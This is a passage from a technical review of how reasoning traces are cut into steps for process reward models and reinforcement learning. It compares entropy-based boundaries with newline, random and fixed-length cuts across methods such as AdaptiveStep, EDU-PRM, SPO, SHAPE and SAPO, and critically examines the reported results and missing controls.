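| MATH500 | Mistral | 25.00 | 27.60 | 27.80 | 28.60 | 26.80 |
| MATH500 | Llama | 38.80 | 41.00 | 38.60 | 42.00 | 41.20 |

Both AdaptiveStep PRMs improve on greedy decoding in all four rows, and neither baseline does so in all four. The reported gains of 3.15% on GSM8K and 14.4% on MATH500 are relative. With the Mistral policy, accuracy rose by 2.43 percentage points on GSM8K (32 more problems out of 1,319) and 3.6 points on MATH500 (18 more out of 500).

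On MATH500, ASPRM-L beats Math-Shepherd by five problems with either policy, which could easily be chance. ASPRM-M, which shares Math-Shepherd's base model, beats it on GSM8K but is slightly behind on MATH500 with the Mistral policy.

For code, guidance from ASPRM-D raised accuracy on the LeetCode test set from 26.28% to 28.00%, or three more problems out of 175. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, accuracy rose from 19.21% to 19.92%. Liu and colleagues again report these as relative gains, of 6.54% and 3.70%.

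The procedure also suits AdaptiveStep because it takes a score right after an uncertain token, often in the middle of a line. AdaptiveStep's PRMs were trained on prefixes that end there, while the baselines were trained to score complete lines. The baselines' failures on GSM8K may therefore reflect unfamiliar input more than poor judgment of the mathematics. This is a good reason to train a PRM on such prefixes if it will be used this way, but that is a narrower claim than that low-confidence boundaries make step scores more informative in general.

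Even in the best case, guidance gains far less than Best-of-N. With the Mistral policy on GSM8K, ASPRM-L reaches 79.53% by choosing tokens and 90.45% by choosing among 64 solutions. Some gap is expected, because generating 64 solutions takes much more computation. Two weaknesses described earlier probably also contribute. The PRM can't correct the policy's confident errors, such as the product 418. Where it does choose, tokens with $V = 0.9$ and $V = 0.3$ have ideal scores of nearly 1 and 0.94, so a small error in the PRM can reverse their ranking.

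Liu and colleagues write that the improvement comes without additional inference overhead. The method avoids sampling many solutions, but it takes more computation than greedy decoding because the PRM is about as large as the policy and has to process the question, the growing solution and several candidate tokens.

### Transfer to other policies and subjects

To test whether the training data transfer between policies, Liu and colleagues had the Llama policy write and label 371,583 solutions, then trained a Mistral-based PRM on them. This PRM did worse than ASPRM-M in Best-of-64 on all four combinations of policy and problem set. On the Mistral policy's GSM8K solutions, for example, accuracy fell from 85.82% to 83.40%. Guided decoding accuracy rose by at most 0.8 points in three cases and fell by 0.07 points in the fourth.

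Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of reasonable but limited transfer. Limited transfer can explain the result for the Mistral policy's solutions, but the new PRM also ranked the Llama policy's solutions less well, even though it was trained on data that policy had written. A stronger policy recovers from more of its mistakes, so its hard labels may have been positive more often and given the PRM less to learn from. Liu and colleagues don't report the share of positive labels, which would help check this.

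AdaptiveStep also includes tests on a harder variant of GSM8K from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that alters the original problems. The Mistral policy's greedy accuracy was 22.80%. Best-of-64 reached 51.56% with ASPRM-L but only 37.88% with ASPRM-M, another large gap between PRMs with the same training data. Guided decoding gave about 24.6% with either PRM.

Transfer between mathematics and code was uneven:

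| PRM | Test problems | Greedy | Best-of-64 | Guided decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPRM-L (mathematics) | LeetCode | 26.28 | 34.29 | 28.00 |
| ASPRM-L (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench | 19.21 | 22.30 | 19.21 |
| ASPRM-D (code) | GSM8K | 77.10 | 75.13 | 75.28 |
| ASPRM-D (code) | MATH500 | 25.00 | 30.00 | 26.00 |

The mathematics PRM did surprisingly well on LeetCode. It matched ASPRM-D's score in guided decoding, and in Best-of-64 it solved 60 of the 175 problems, compared with 66 for ASPRM-D. The code PRM's choices on GSM8K, however, were worse than greedy decoding. Liu and colleagues suspect that it was trained on much longer texts and had seen too few low-confidence points in short ones.

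Adding the code samples to the mathematics data improved the Mistral-based PRM on both mathematics tests. On MATH500, the guided decoding score rose from 26.80% to 29.00%, slightly above ASPRM-L. Adding mathematics to the code data made no difference on LeetCode. On LiveCodeBench, it raised the guided decoding score from 19.92% to 20.33% but lowered the Best-of-64 score. The mixed sets were also larger, so some of the benefit may come from the extra data.

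The slides go further and claim that AdaptiveStep generalises and transfers better than rigid splitting. The experiments on policies and subjects can't show this, because none includes a PRM trained on rigidly split steps.

### The missing newline control

Liu and colleagues compared their PRM with existing PRMs that differ from it in their training problems, in the models that wrote the solutions and rollouts, and in some comparisons also in the base model. These comparisons therefore don't isolate the effect of the step boundaries. That would have required cutting the same 388,403 solutions at newlines, labeling them with rollouts from the same policy and training the same base model.

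The choice of rollout model matters too, because the labels reflect that model's chances of success, a limitation that *SCAN* (2025) also points out. In AdaptiveStep, the Mistral policy wrote the solutions, labelled them and supplied half of the mathematics test cases. AdaptiveStep's PRMs therefore learned $V$ for the policy under test, while Math-Shepherd learned it for a different model. This alone could give AdaptiveStep an advantage on the Mistral policy's solutions, regardless of where it placed the step boundaries.

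A second control would train a PRM on the same number of boundaries, placed at random. AdaptiveStep's boundaries fall on many kinds of tokens, and this variety could help a PRM even if low confidence were irrelevant. ASPRM-M also gets good results when its scores are read at random positions, which Liu and colleagues credit to variety. Only this control could distinguish the effect of low confidence from that of variety.

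Liu and colleagues also did not compare the 2% quota with other values. They chose it by analogy with human thinking, so a different quota might have beaten the baselines more clearly, or a much smaller one might have done as well with fewer steps.

It is also unclear how the method would scale to current reasoning models. These solutions average under 200 tokens. At the same quota, a 4,200-token trace, the average length in Bogdan and colleagues' experiments, would have about 84 low-confidence boundaries and need about 680 rollouts, many of them thousands of tokens long. Models that write such traces also correct many of their own mistakes, so even more of the hard labels would be positive.

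### Later use and criticism

No one seems to have independently replicated the PRM experiments. AIMS's *AdaptiveStep candidate pools*, an entry in a benchmark database at Stanford University, uses the released data to record which candidate solutions were correct. These records measure the policies that wrote the solutions, not the PRMs or guided decoding.

*Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) compares two ways of dividing a 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, at keywords or at low points in its smoothed log-probabilities. The confidence-based segments gave 64.91% accuracy, compared with 64.72% for the keywords, and responses that were 2% shorter on average. The method trains a policy directly and uses a different cutting rule from AdaptiveStep, so it can't replace the missing control. But the comparison shows that a fixed list of words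 can come very close to a confidence-based rule when the rest of the training is the same.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) objects that fixed delimiters can split a step at an awkward point in the syntax, and a PRM may penalise a valid partial step solely because of that split. The objection applies at least as much to AdaptiveStep, which can end a step inside a formula or directly after a conjunction. The survey recommends letting models learn to mark their own units of reasoning.

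*StepWiser* does something similar by having the policy divide its own reasoning into chunks. In its example, the line "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" falls in the ninth chunk when a program splits the text at blank lines, but in the third when the policy divides it. Splitting at blank lines produces many fragments like this one, which only announce a calculation. A policy can learn to keep the announcement and the calculation together, whereas AdaptiveStep would separate them whenever the policy was unsure of a word in between.

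## Branching the search at high-entropy tokens

In AdaptiveStep's guided decoding, the PRM picks one candidate at each uncertain token and the search drops the others. A search can instead keep several candidates and finish a solution from each. The uncertain token then becomes a branching point and ends a step, because all the branches share the text before it.

Cao and colleagues at Huawei built EDU-PRM on this double use. It works well there because the policy always takes its top candidate between forks. All prefixes that end between the same two forks therefore lead to the same finished solutions and get the same label, so an extra boundary there would only repeat that label.

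### Growing and labelling the tree

The forking rule described earlier continues with the top two candidate tokens wherever the entropy exceeds 1.0. Repeating this on each new branch builds a binary tree. Once the tree reaches its maximum number of branches, the policy finishes every branch without further forks. Each fragment's label is the share of branches passing through it that reach the right answer.

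Each fork turns one branch into two, so a tree with $F$ forks has $F+1$ solutions. If every path from the root passes through $d$ forks, there are $2^d$ solutions, which is eight for $d=3$, 128 for $d=7$ and over a million for $d=20$. The tree therefore needs a maximum size.

In a small made-up tree, fragment A runs from the question to the first fork, where it splits into B and C. C continues to an answer without splitting. B splits into D and E, and D splits into F and G. E and F end in right answers, while C and G end in wrong ones.

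| Fragment | Final answers below it | Right | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C, E, F, G | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| B | E, F, G | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| C | C | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| D | F, G | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| E | E | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| F | F | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| G | G | 0 of 1 | 0 |

Four solutions label seven fragments because each answer counts towards every fragment on its path. With separate rollouts, as in *Math-Shepherd*, the three unfinished fragments (A, B and D) would need eight completions each, or 24 in total.

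The saving makes some labels crude. If all branches fork equally often, about half of the fragments that end in a fork have only two answers below them, so their labels can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. But labels high in the tree average many answers and don't saturate as AdaptiveStep's hard labels do.

These labels also count every answer equally, however unlikely its branch was, so they don't estimate $V$ for the policy as it normally samples. Suppose the top candidate was four times as likely as the second at every fork, with B, D and F following the top candidates. Weighting each answer by the probability of its branch would raise A's label from 0.50 to 0.67. The number of forks also affects the label. If C had forked twice more and produced only wrong answers, A's label would fall to 0.33, although the policy would be no more likely to choose C.

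Confident errors are worse in a greedy tree. A policy that assigns probability 0.98 to the wrong product, 418, will generate it on every branch that reaches the multiplication. If every branch reaches the multiplication, every fragment gets a label of 0, including the correct setup.

### PRMs trained on the trees

Cao and colleagues generated up to 100 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. This gave about 1.42 million training instances, or 189 per problem. A binary tree with 95 solutions has 189 fragments, so the total is consistent with one instance per fragment. They describe 52% of the labels as hard and 48% as soft. About half of the fragments in such a tree are finished solutions, which probably received the hard labels.

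They trained PRMs from the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and tested them on ProcessBench, a set of solutions with the errors marked. They tested only whether the PRMs could tell right solutions from wrong ones, not whether the PRMs could locate the first error. Half of the solutions are wrong, so guessing would score 50%.

| PRM | Size | GSM8K | MATH | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
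| EDU-PRM | 72B | 94.2 | 88.4 | 77.2 |
| EDU-PRM with sampling between forks | 72B | 71.0 | 76.4 | 69.7 |
| Math-Shepherd, retrained | 72B | 74.5 | 77.8 | 71.0 |
| OmegaPRM, retrained | 72B | 90.5 | 79.8 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 72B | 96.0 | 87.8 | 79.8 |
| EDU-PRM | 7B | 55.2 | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| Math-Shepherd, retrained | 7B | 57.2 | 62.9 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 7B | 88.8 | 82.4 | 74.1 |

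On the MATH part, the 72B EDU-PRM correctly judged six more solutions out of 1,000 than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a strong open PRM. It correctly judged seven fewer out of 400 on GSM8K and 26 fewer out of 1,000 on the Olympiad problems. Cao and colleagues report using 1.5% as much training data as Qwen. That figure probably counts problems rather than labels, since their 1.42 million labels would otherwise imply about 95 million for Qwen.

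The 7B EDU-PRM barely beat guessing, and the retrained Math-Shepherd of the same size did better on all three parts. On MATH, the 7B EDU-PRM seems to have accepted only 13% of the correct solutions, though 96% of those it accepted were correct. Part of the problem is therefore its threshold for accepting a solution. It ranks solutions better than these scores suggest. In Best-of-64 on MATH, it chose a correct solution 50.6% of the time, compared with 46.2% for the retrained Math-Shepherd.

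Retraining the two baselines on the same problems and base models removes a weakness of the AdaptiveStep experiments. But EDU-PRM differs from both baselines in both how the policy writes the solutions and where the steps end. The variant with sampling helps separate these two differences. It forks at the same entropy threshold but draws tokens at temperature 0.7 between forks, and it scored below the retrained 72B Math-Shepherd on all three parts of ProcessBench. The variant also did no better than Math-Shepherd in best-of-64 on MATH, scoring 60.3% against 60.4%, while EDU-PRM scored 64.7%.

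Entropy-based boundaries did no better than Math-Shepherd's steps when the policy sampled normally. Greedy decoding between forks may help because a solution's success then depends only on the choices at the forks, while sampling adds noise to the labels. Training a PRM on a greedy tree that forks at the start of lines would show whether the entropy matters, but Cao and colleagues didn't do this.

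### Accuracy for the tokens spent

The same trees can supply candidate solutions at test time, with the 72B EDU-PRM choosing among them. Cao and colleagues compared this with independent sampling at temperature 0.7, using the same PRM. On MATH they found:

| Maximum solutions | Independent: accuracy | Tokens | Tree: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.2% | 530 | 41.8% | 511 |
| 2 | 48.9% | 1,056 | 50.7% | 700 |
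| 4 | 53.9% | 2,146 | 55.0% | 946 |
| 8 | 57.2% | 4,338 | 57.4% | 2,988 |
| 16 | 61.3% | 8,650 | 62.4% | 5,980 |
| 64 | 64.7% | 34,623 | 67.3% | 23,546 |

With eight solutions, the tree matched independent sampling with 31% fewer tokens. With 64, it was 2.6 points better and used 32% fewer.

The token counts for small trees are hard to believe. Going from one solution to four added only 435 tokens in total, but the next four solutions added about 510 each, the length of a whole solution. A branch adds few tokens only if it forks late, and most forks in these trees are early.

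Greedy decoding also accounts for some of the advantage. Before any fork, a single greedy solution to the Olympiad problems was right 20.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a single sampled one. With two solutions each, the gap narrowed to 2.3 percentage points (21.7% against 19.4%).

A pruned variant drops branches that the PRM scores below 0.2. With up to 64 branches on MATH, it used 3% fewer tokens but lost 2.1 points of accuracy. Raising the cut-off to 0.4 reduced token use to 6,896, but accuracy fell to 59.2%. An unpruned tree with 16 branches reached 62.4% with fewer tokens. The published token counts for light pruning with eight branches are inconsistent, with 57.1% accuracy listed at both 2,031 and 2,988 tokens.

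Cao and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which looks up to three steps ahead before choosing which branches to extend. It reached 57.2% with 2,633 tokens, about as efficient as the plain tree at that token count. Raising its limit to 64 branches did not improve the result, but it used only 3,963 tokens, a sixth of what the plain tree used. Both searches fork by entropy, so this comparison provides little evidence about where to fork.

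### The entropy threshold and early forks

With at most eight branches, lowering the entropy threshold from 2.4 to 0.8 raised accuracy on MATH from 49.4% to 58.1% and average token use from 1,880 to 3,047. Some of the gain comes from more search. But at a threshold of 2.0, where the tree forked only at the most uncertain tokens, it scored 51.1% with 2,082 tokens, while four independent samples did better, scoring 53.9% with 2,146.

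This fits poorly with the idea that the most uncertain tokens are the most decisive. It makes more sense if very high entropy often reflects many possible wordings. On the Olympiad problems, the threshold hardly mattered, and accuracy stayed between 25.1% and 26.9%.

Cao and colleagues found that branching often occurs near the very start of a solution, and that lower thresholds move it earlier. The limit on branches probably explains much of this. A tree limited to eight branches reaches that limit after three rounds of forking. If one token in 20 exceeds the threshold, this takes about 60 tokens, while solutions average about 500. More tokens exceed a lower threshold, so the tree reaches its limit sooner.

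The training trees could fork six or seven times per branch, which at the same rate spans about 130 tokens. Step-level labels would therefore cover little more than the opening of each solution. The rest would be one long fragment labelled only by whether the final answer is right, which is the label an outcome reward model (ORM) learns from.

Early forks can be useful. In token-replacement experiments by Deng and colleagues, changes in the first fifth of a solution had much larger effects than changes in the last fifth. But a tree that reaches its branch limit after 60 tokens can't fork at an error in the middle of a later calculation. Branches that split early also share little text, so they save few tokens, and a fork between two synonyms uses as much compute as any other.

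### Choosing forks after the trace is finished

A search can avoid filling up early by writing complete traces first. Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRL*, use a search called EPTree that works this way:

1. Write $M$ complete traces.
2. In each, find the $N$ tokens with the highest uncertainty, leaving out those near the end.
3. Write $T$ new continuations from just before each of these tokens.
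4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if the budget allows.

After $L$ rounds there are $M(1+NTL)$ solutions. Six traces, with two forks each, two continuations per fork and one round, give 30.

Hou and colleagues call their measure entropy, but it is the negative log-probability of the emitted token, so it ranks tokens the way AdaptiveStep does. In the shirt problem, it would rank the low-probability "20" first, whereas EDU-PRM's entropy rule would not branch there. New continuations start before the "20", so nearly all of them would write "30" instead.

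*ETTRL* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of fork for reinforcement learning on problems without known answers, treating the most common answer as correct. It replaces 64 independent solutions with 12 small trees of five solutions each. Training with the trees raised a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.8% to 21.0%, though an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on MATH500 fell from 63.7% to 59.5%.

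They put the token cost at 60% of independent sampling, but they derived this figure by assuming that forks are spread evenly over the trace. If the average fork comes after a share $r$ of the trace, a tree with four extra branches costs

$$\frac{1 + 4(1-r)}{5}$$

of what five separate solutions would. That is 60% for $r = 0.5$ but 92% for $r = 0.1$. Liu, He and colleagues also had no trees with random or newline forks, so their gains may come from using trees at all.

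### Uncertain forks against random ones

Hou and colleagues did test random forks, on 500 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. They counted how often at least one solution was right:

| Solutions | Forks | At least one right | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | None | 52.4% | 19,858 |
| 30 | Random | 54.8% | 24,213 |
| 30 | Most uncertain tokens | 56.9% | 22,268 |
| 64 | None | 67.4% | 79,367 |
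| 136 | Random | 70.0% | 89,452 |
| 136 | Most uncertain tokens | 71.0% | 77,768 |

Forking at high-entropy tokens did better than forking at random in both cases and used 8% and 13% fewer tokens, so extra computation can't explain the difference. The gains are small, about ten problems in the first case and five in the second.

In *Entropy-Tree*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a clearer advantage over random forks made at the same rate, on MATH500 with a 7-billion-parameter model. Their method forks only where entropy is high and the top candidate attends strongly to some earlier token. The attention condition is meant to exclude words such as "the", and the advantage may come from either condition. Their main comparison, with 20 solutions per method, did not include random forks. On MATH500, the tree found at least one right answer for 83.4% of problems with the 7B model, against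 80.6% for independent sampling, but with the 14B model it did worse, at 85.6% against 88.4%. This comparison matched the methods on number of solutions rather than tokens, which if anything favours independent sampling, because the tree's branches share text and so use fewer tokens.

In *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, Yu, Jang and Yu (2026) report the least favourable result for token entropy. They used a 3-billion-parameter model to generate one trace for each 2026 AIME problem, then applied several rules to that same trace, each choosing four places to branch. With four new branches at each place, every rule gave 17 solutions per problem, including the original trace.

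| Where the forks were | Problems with a right answer |
|---|---|
| Random positions | 10.0% |
| Highest-entropy tokens | 12.0% |
| Equal intervals | 13.3% |
| Highest-entropy tokens, at least 5% of the trace apart | 14.0% |
| Highest-entropy tokens, at least 10% apart | 15.3% |
| Starts of the sentences with the highest average entropy | 17.3% |

High-entropy tokens tend to cluster, so all four forks can land in one short passage and explore nearly the same decision. Spacing the forks evenly did slightly better than choosing the most uncertain tokens. With a minimum distance between forks, choosing by entropy did better than even spacing, which suggests that entropy carries useful information once the forks are spread out.

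The differences are small. Over 150 attempts (30 problems, five repetitions each), highest-entropy tokens beat random positions by three attempts, and the sentence rule beat highest-entropy tokens by eight. Yu and colleagues conclude that average sentence entropy finds more meaningful decisions. But they didn't try forking at the starts of random sentences, so the advantage may partly come from starting a branch with a new sentence.

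Hou and colleagues found that their fork positions were roughly uniform, but they pooled forks from many traces. This clustering could still occur within each trace, because the pooled positions will look uniform if each trace has its cluster in a different place.

Other methods now spread forks out. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026), which trains agents that use tools, requires at least 64 tokens between forks and considers forking only between an agent's actions. *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (2026) gives lower priority to further forks on the same path or near the same position, because ranking by entropy alone can concentrate most of the budget on a few traces.

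### Uncertain forks against newlines

High-entropy tokens and paragraph breaks partly coincide as places to fork. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) examines wrong solutions to AIME problems and reports that entropy is consistently high just after a paragraph break. These breaks make up 2–3% of positions, but 18–35% of the most uncertain positions lie within two tokens of one. Some of this overlap would occur by chance, because the five-token windows around the breaks cover up to 10–15% of the text. A search that forks only at paragraph breaks would miss the remaining uncertain positions, which are at least 65% of the total.

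Li, Callanan and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning*, compared branching at every step with branching only at high-entropy tokens. Their baseline is a beam search that keeps four partial solutions. Steps end at a blank line or at a full stop with a line break. After each step, the baseline generates four continuations of each partial solution, and a PRM picks the best four of the 16. The entropy-gated version generates only one continuation of each partial solution. If the entropy passes a threshold at any token in that continuation, the search goes back to the first such token and generates four continuations from there. If this happens for one of the four partial solutions, the PRM scores seven candidates instead of 16.

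On MATH500, the entropy-gated search beat the newline beam search by 1.0 to 3.6 points with five of six models and lost by 1.6 points with the smallest Llama model. On GSM8K, it won with all three Qwen models and lost with all three Llama models. It also ran 31% to 75% faster on average, depending on the benchmark. The newline search therefore used more compute, so the wins are good evidence for the entropy-gated search.

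These results are weaker evidence that the placement of the forks matters, since the entropy-gated search also makes fewer forks. A search that forked at the first newline after each uncertain token would separate the two effects.

The threshold mattered a great deal. Li and colleagues measure entropy in bits, and for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH500 they report:

| Threshold (bits) | Accuracy |
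|---|---|
| Beam search at newlines | 82.4% |
| 0.5 | 69.0% |
| 1.0 | 79.8% |
| 2.0 | 84.8% |
| 3.0 | 84.9% |
| No forks, majority vote | 78.4% |

Forking at a threshold of 0.5 bits (0.35 nats) did far worse than forking at newlines or not forking at all, and the two smaller Qwen models had the same dip, so mildly uncertain tokens were poor places to fork in this search. The best threshold for this model was 3.0 bits (2.1 nats), the entropy of eight equally likely tokens. EDU-PRM's trees did badly at about that level, so a threshold that works well in one search may work poorly in another.

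Li and colleagues say they tuned the threshold on validation data. But the beam-search accuracies in this sweep exactly match those in their main results for all six models and both benchmarks in the sweep. So they probably chose the thresholds using the test questions, which could account for a good part of a lead of one to three points.

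## Entropy-based segments in reinforcement learning, compared with other cuts

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers starts from the same material as a search: several solutions to one problem, some right and some wrong. It uses them to change the policy. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each solution's reward $R_i$ with the rewards of the others in its group:

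$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

This number is called the advantage. If it is positive, the update makes the solution's tokens more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. For example, if right solutions get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, and two of eight solutions are right, the right ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58.

Every token in a solution gets the same advantage. If a wrong solution has nine good lines and a mistake in the tenth, the update discourages all ten. If a correct solution includes a pointless detour, the update encourages the detour too.

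The credit and blame that GRPO misplaces tend to cancel over many samples, because good steps turn up more often in right solutions than in wrong ones. They still add noise, and Ielanskyi and colleagues also name high variance as GRPO's weakness. Giving each step its own $\Delta V$ should reduce the noise. With exact values of $V$, the average update would be the same wherever the boundaries were, provided that each boundary's position depended only on the text before it.

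Four methods apply confidence-based steps to this problem and include some comparison with other cuts. Three are SPO, SAPO and PRPO, whose cutting rules appeared earlier. The fourth comes from Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*. The table gives accuracy in percent, with GRPO as the version without step-level credit:

| Method and problems | Untrained | GRPO | Other cuts | Confidence-based cuts |
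|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO, GSM8K | – | 45.7 | Newlines and equal lengths: both below 56.7 | 56.7 |
| SHAPE, AIME 2024 | – | 34.7 | Without entropy cuts: 36.8 | 37.1 |
| SAPO, Geo3K | 42.60 | 51.58 | Newlines: 41.60; prompted steps: 41.60 | Low probability: 44.43; entropy: 52.75 |
| SAPO, LogicVista | 39.15 | 45.86 | Newlines: 46.09; prompted steps: 48.10 | Low probability: 44.97; entropy: 47.30 |
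| SAPO, MathVerse | 30.58 | 44.80 | Newlines: 42.13; prompted steps: 42.77 | Low probability: 41.62; entropy: 45.81 |
| PRPO, MATH500 | 49.8 | 61.2 | Random: 2.4; equal lengths: 29.8 | 64.4 |

Entropy-based cuts outperform the other cuts in every comparison except the one with prompted steps on LogicVista. The margins range from 0.3 to 62 points, which is too wide for one explanation.

### SPO: full rollouts at each boundary

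SPO estimates $V$ at segment boundaries from rollouts and uses the difference between neighbouring estimates as the segment's advantage. Guo and colleagues add a probability mask, which restricts the update to tokens with a probability below 0.9.

One experiment trained RhoMath, a 1.1-billion-parameter mathematics model, on GSM8K and compared three ways of splitting its solutions: at line breaks, into three segments of equal length, and at every fifth uncertain token. Splitting at uncertain tokens gave the best test accuracy with the fewest rollouts. It also produced fewer boundaries than the other two methods, so extra boundaries can't explain the result.

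However, the mask seems to matter more than the segments. Removing it lowered SPO's accuracy from 56.7% to 55.0%. When Guo and colleagues added it to GRPO, which has no segments, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 53.6%. That closed more than two-thirds of the 11-point gap between GRPO and SPO, and segment-level credit added the remaining 3.1 points.

Wang, Yu and colleagues found a similar effect in larger models. They trained Qwen3-32B with whole-trace rewards but updated it only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 63.5%, compared with 55.8% when they updated it on every token. The gain was only about one point for the 8-billion-parameter version. Low confidence may therefore be more useful for choosing which tokens to update on than for choosing where a step ends.

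Guo and colleagues also varied the number of uncertain tokens per segment. Two per segment did slightly better than five, while 100 did much worse. A GSM8K solution has fewer than 100 uncertain tokens, so the last setting in effect treats the whole solution as one segment. A few segments are clearly better than one, but this result doesn't show that they have to end at uncertain tokens.

On MATH, a harder benchmark, SPO with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model was about as accurate as VinePPO, an earlier method that runs rollouts at line breaks, but needed less computation because it used far fewer segments. Gao and colleagues report that SAPO beat VinePPO by 4.1 points and SPO by 6.0 on GSM8K. If both gaps refer to the same model, VinePPO's line-break steps did better than SPO's segments on GSM8K.

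For long traces, SPO uses fixed-length segments and organises its samples as a tree in which each node has six continuations. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B this way. On MATH500, it scored 73.6% with a limit of about 2,000 tokens, compared with 62.0% for GRPO. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the scores were 84.8% and 84.0%. Segment-level credit mainly helped this model reach its answers sooner. The segment boundaries were not based on confidence, although the mask still used it.

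### SHAPE: short rollouts and the number of segments

Full rollouts take a lot of compute for models that reason at length. Ielanskyi and colleagues needed 100 GPU-hours to estimate values for 30 AIME problems with up to 40 segments each. They also found that cutting rollouts short lost many completions, including correct ones.

Ai and colleagues avoid long rollouts by making the policy answer at once:

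1. Find the tokens whose entropy exceeds a threshold, and choose boundaries among them so that the trace has $K$ segments.
2. At each boundary, stop the reasoning and sample eight answers of at most 16 tokens.
3. Use the share of right answers as the boundary's potential, $\Phi$.
4. Reward segments that raise $\Phi$, with a small penalty for length.

Unlike $V$, the potential measures whether the policy can answer now, so SHAPE, like PACR, will tend to credit calculations rather than the plans that led to them.

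If $\Phi_k$ is the potential where segment $k$ begins and $\Phi_{k+1}$ the potential where it ends, the segment's advantage is

$$A_k = R + 0.3\,(\gamma_k \Phi_{k+1} - \Phi_k)$$

where $R$ is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\gamma_k$ falls from 1 to 0.9 as the segment gets longer. Suppose a segment raises the potential from 0.25 to 0.5. If it is very short, it earns a bonus of 0.075, and if it is long, 0.06.

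The bonus lies between −0.3 and 0.3, so every segment in a correct solution has an advantage of at least 0.7, even one where the policy made a serious mistake. Moving the boundaries should have a limited effect because it changes only the bonus, and most of the credit is the same for every segment.

In the ablation, removing entropy-based segmentation lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 37.1% to 36.8%, or about three answers out of 960, and made solutions 3.5% longer. A difference this small could easily be chance, but Ai and colleagues take the results as evidence that entropy finds logical boundaries better than a fixed rule such as blank lines. They also report a notable loss of accuracy when they stop giving extra weight to high-entropy tokens inside each segment, which again suggests that confidence is more useful for weighting tokens than for choosing where to cut.

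The number of segments, $K$, mattered more than their placement. Accuracy rose substantially as $K$ went from 1 to 8, then levelled off at 16 and 24. Training with eight segments took 1.17 times the resources of training with one. Solutions to AIME 2024 problems averaged about 6,200 tokens after training, so eight segments would average nearly 800 tokens each. Segments this long contain many reasoning steps, so moving a boundary by a line or two would change little.

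A rough calculation suggests why more segments stop helping. Suppose that a method estimates $V$ from $N$ full rollouts at each boundary, and that the uncertainty about the answer shrinks evenly over $K$ segments. The expected squares of the true changes add up to $V_0(1-V_0)$, as shown earlier. Each estimate has a variance of $V(1-V)/N$ and affects the segments on both sides of its boundary. Over the whole trace, the noise adds up to

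$$\frac{K}{N}\,V_0(1-V_0)$$

so noise equals signal when there are as many segments as rollouts per boundary. SPO's nine rollouts and fewer than three segments on GSM8K keep the noise below a third of the signal. SHAPE's gains stopped at eight segments with eight short rollouts each. The match may be partly luck, since $\Phi$ is not $V$, but it shows that a comparison of cutting rules needs to hold the number of segments fixed.

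### SAPO: a critic with many more boundaries

SAPO takes its estimates of $V$ from a critic instead of rollouts. Segment $m$ gets the advantage

$$\hat A_m = \delta_m + \lambda\,\delta_{m+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{m+2} + \dots$$

where $\delta_m$ is the change in the critic's estimate across the segment. At the last segment, the actual reward replaces the final estimate. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate estimates cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus the estimate at the start of the segment. A smaller $\lambda$ gives the critic more influence. Gao and colleagues use 0.99.

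SAPO also changes how far one update can move the policy. PPO, the standard algorithm it builds on, computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one and stops rewarding further change once that ratio passes a limit. SAPO applies the limit to the geometric mean of the ratios in a segment. If three tokens have ratios of 1.3, 1.0 and 0.9, the mean is 1.05. With a typical limit of 1.2, PPO would limit the first token, but SAPO would limit none of them.

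Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on Geo3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. They compared four ways of splitting the model's solutions: at newlines, at "Step 1"-style headings that the prompt requested, after a fixed number of low-probability tokens, and at the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy. On Geo3K, splitting at high-entropy tokens beat splitting at newlines by 11 points.

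However, the number of boundaries changes along with their placement. In a 300-token solution, the entropy rule makes about 90 segments, while a newline rule might make ten. This affects training in at least three ways:

- **Training the critic.** It learns only at boundaries, so the entropy rule gives it about nine times as many examples from the same solutions.
- **Spreading the reward.** With ten segments, the last change in value has a weight of $0.99^9 = 0.91$ in the first segment's advantage. With 90 segments, the weight is $0.99^{89} = 0.41$, so the same $\lambda$ gives the critic much more influence.
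- **Limiting the update.** A ratio averaged over 30 tokens usually stays closer to 1 than one averaged over three, so the limit applies less often.

Any of these could improve or damage training even if the boundaries were random. Gao and colleagues' test of density on Geo3K supports this concern. With the same rule for ranking tokens, accuracy rose as the share of boundary tokens increased from 10% to 30%, then fell as it increased further. They didn't run a control with 30% of tokens chosen at random, which would show how much the entropy contributes.

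When Gao and colleagues replaced the geometric mean with a separate ratio for each token, accuracy on Geo3K also fell, from 52.75% to 47.92%, which is below GRPO's. This drop is almost half the gap between splitting by entropy and splitting at newlines.

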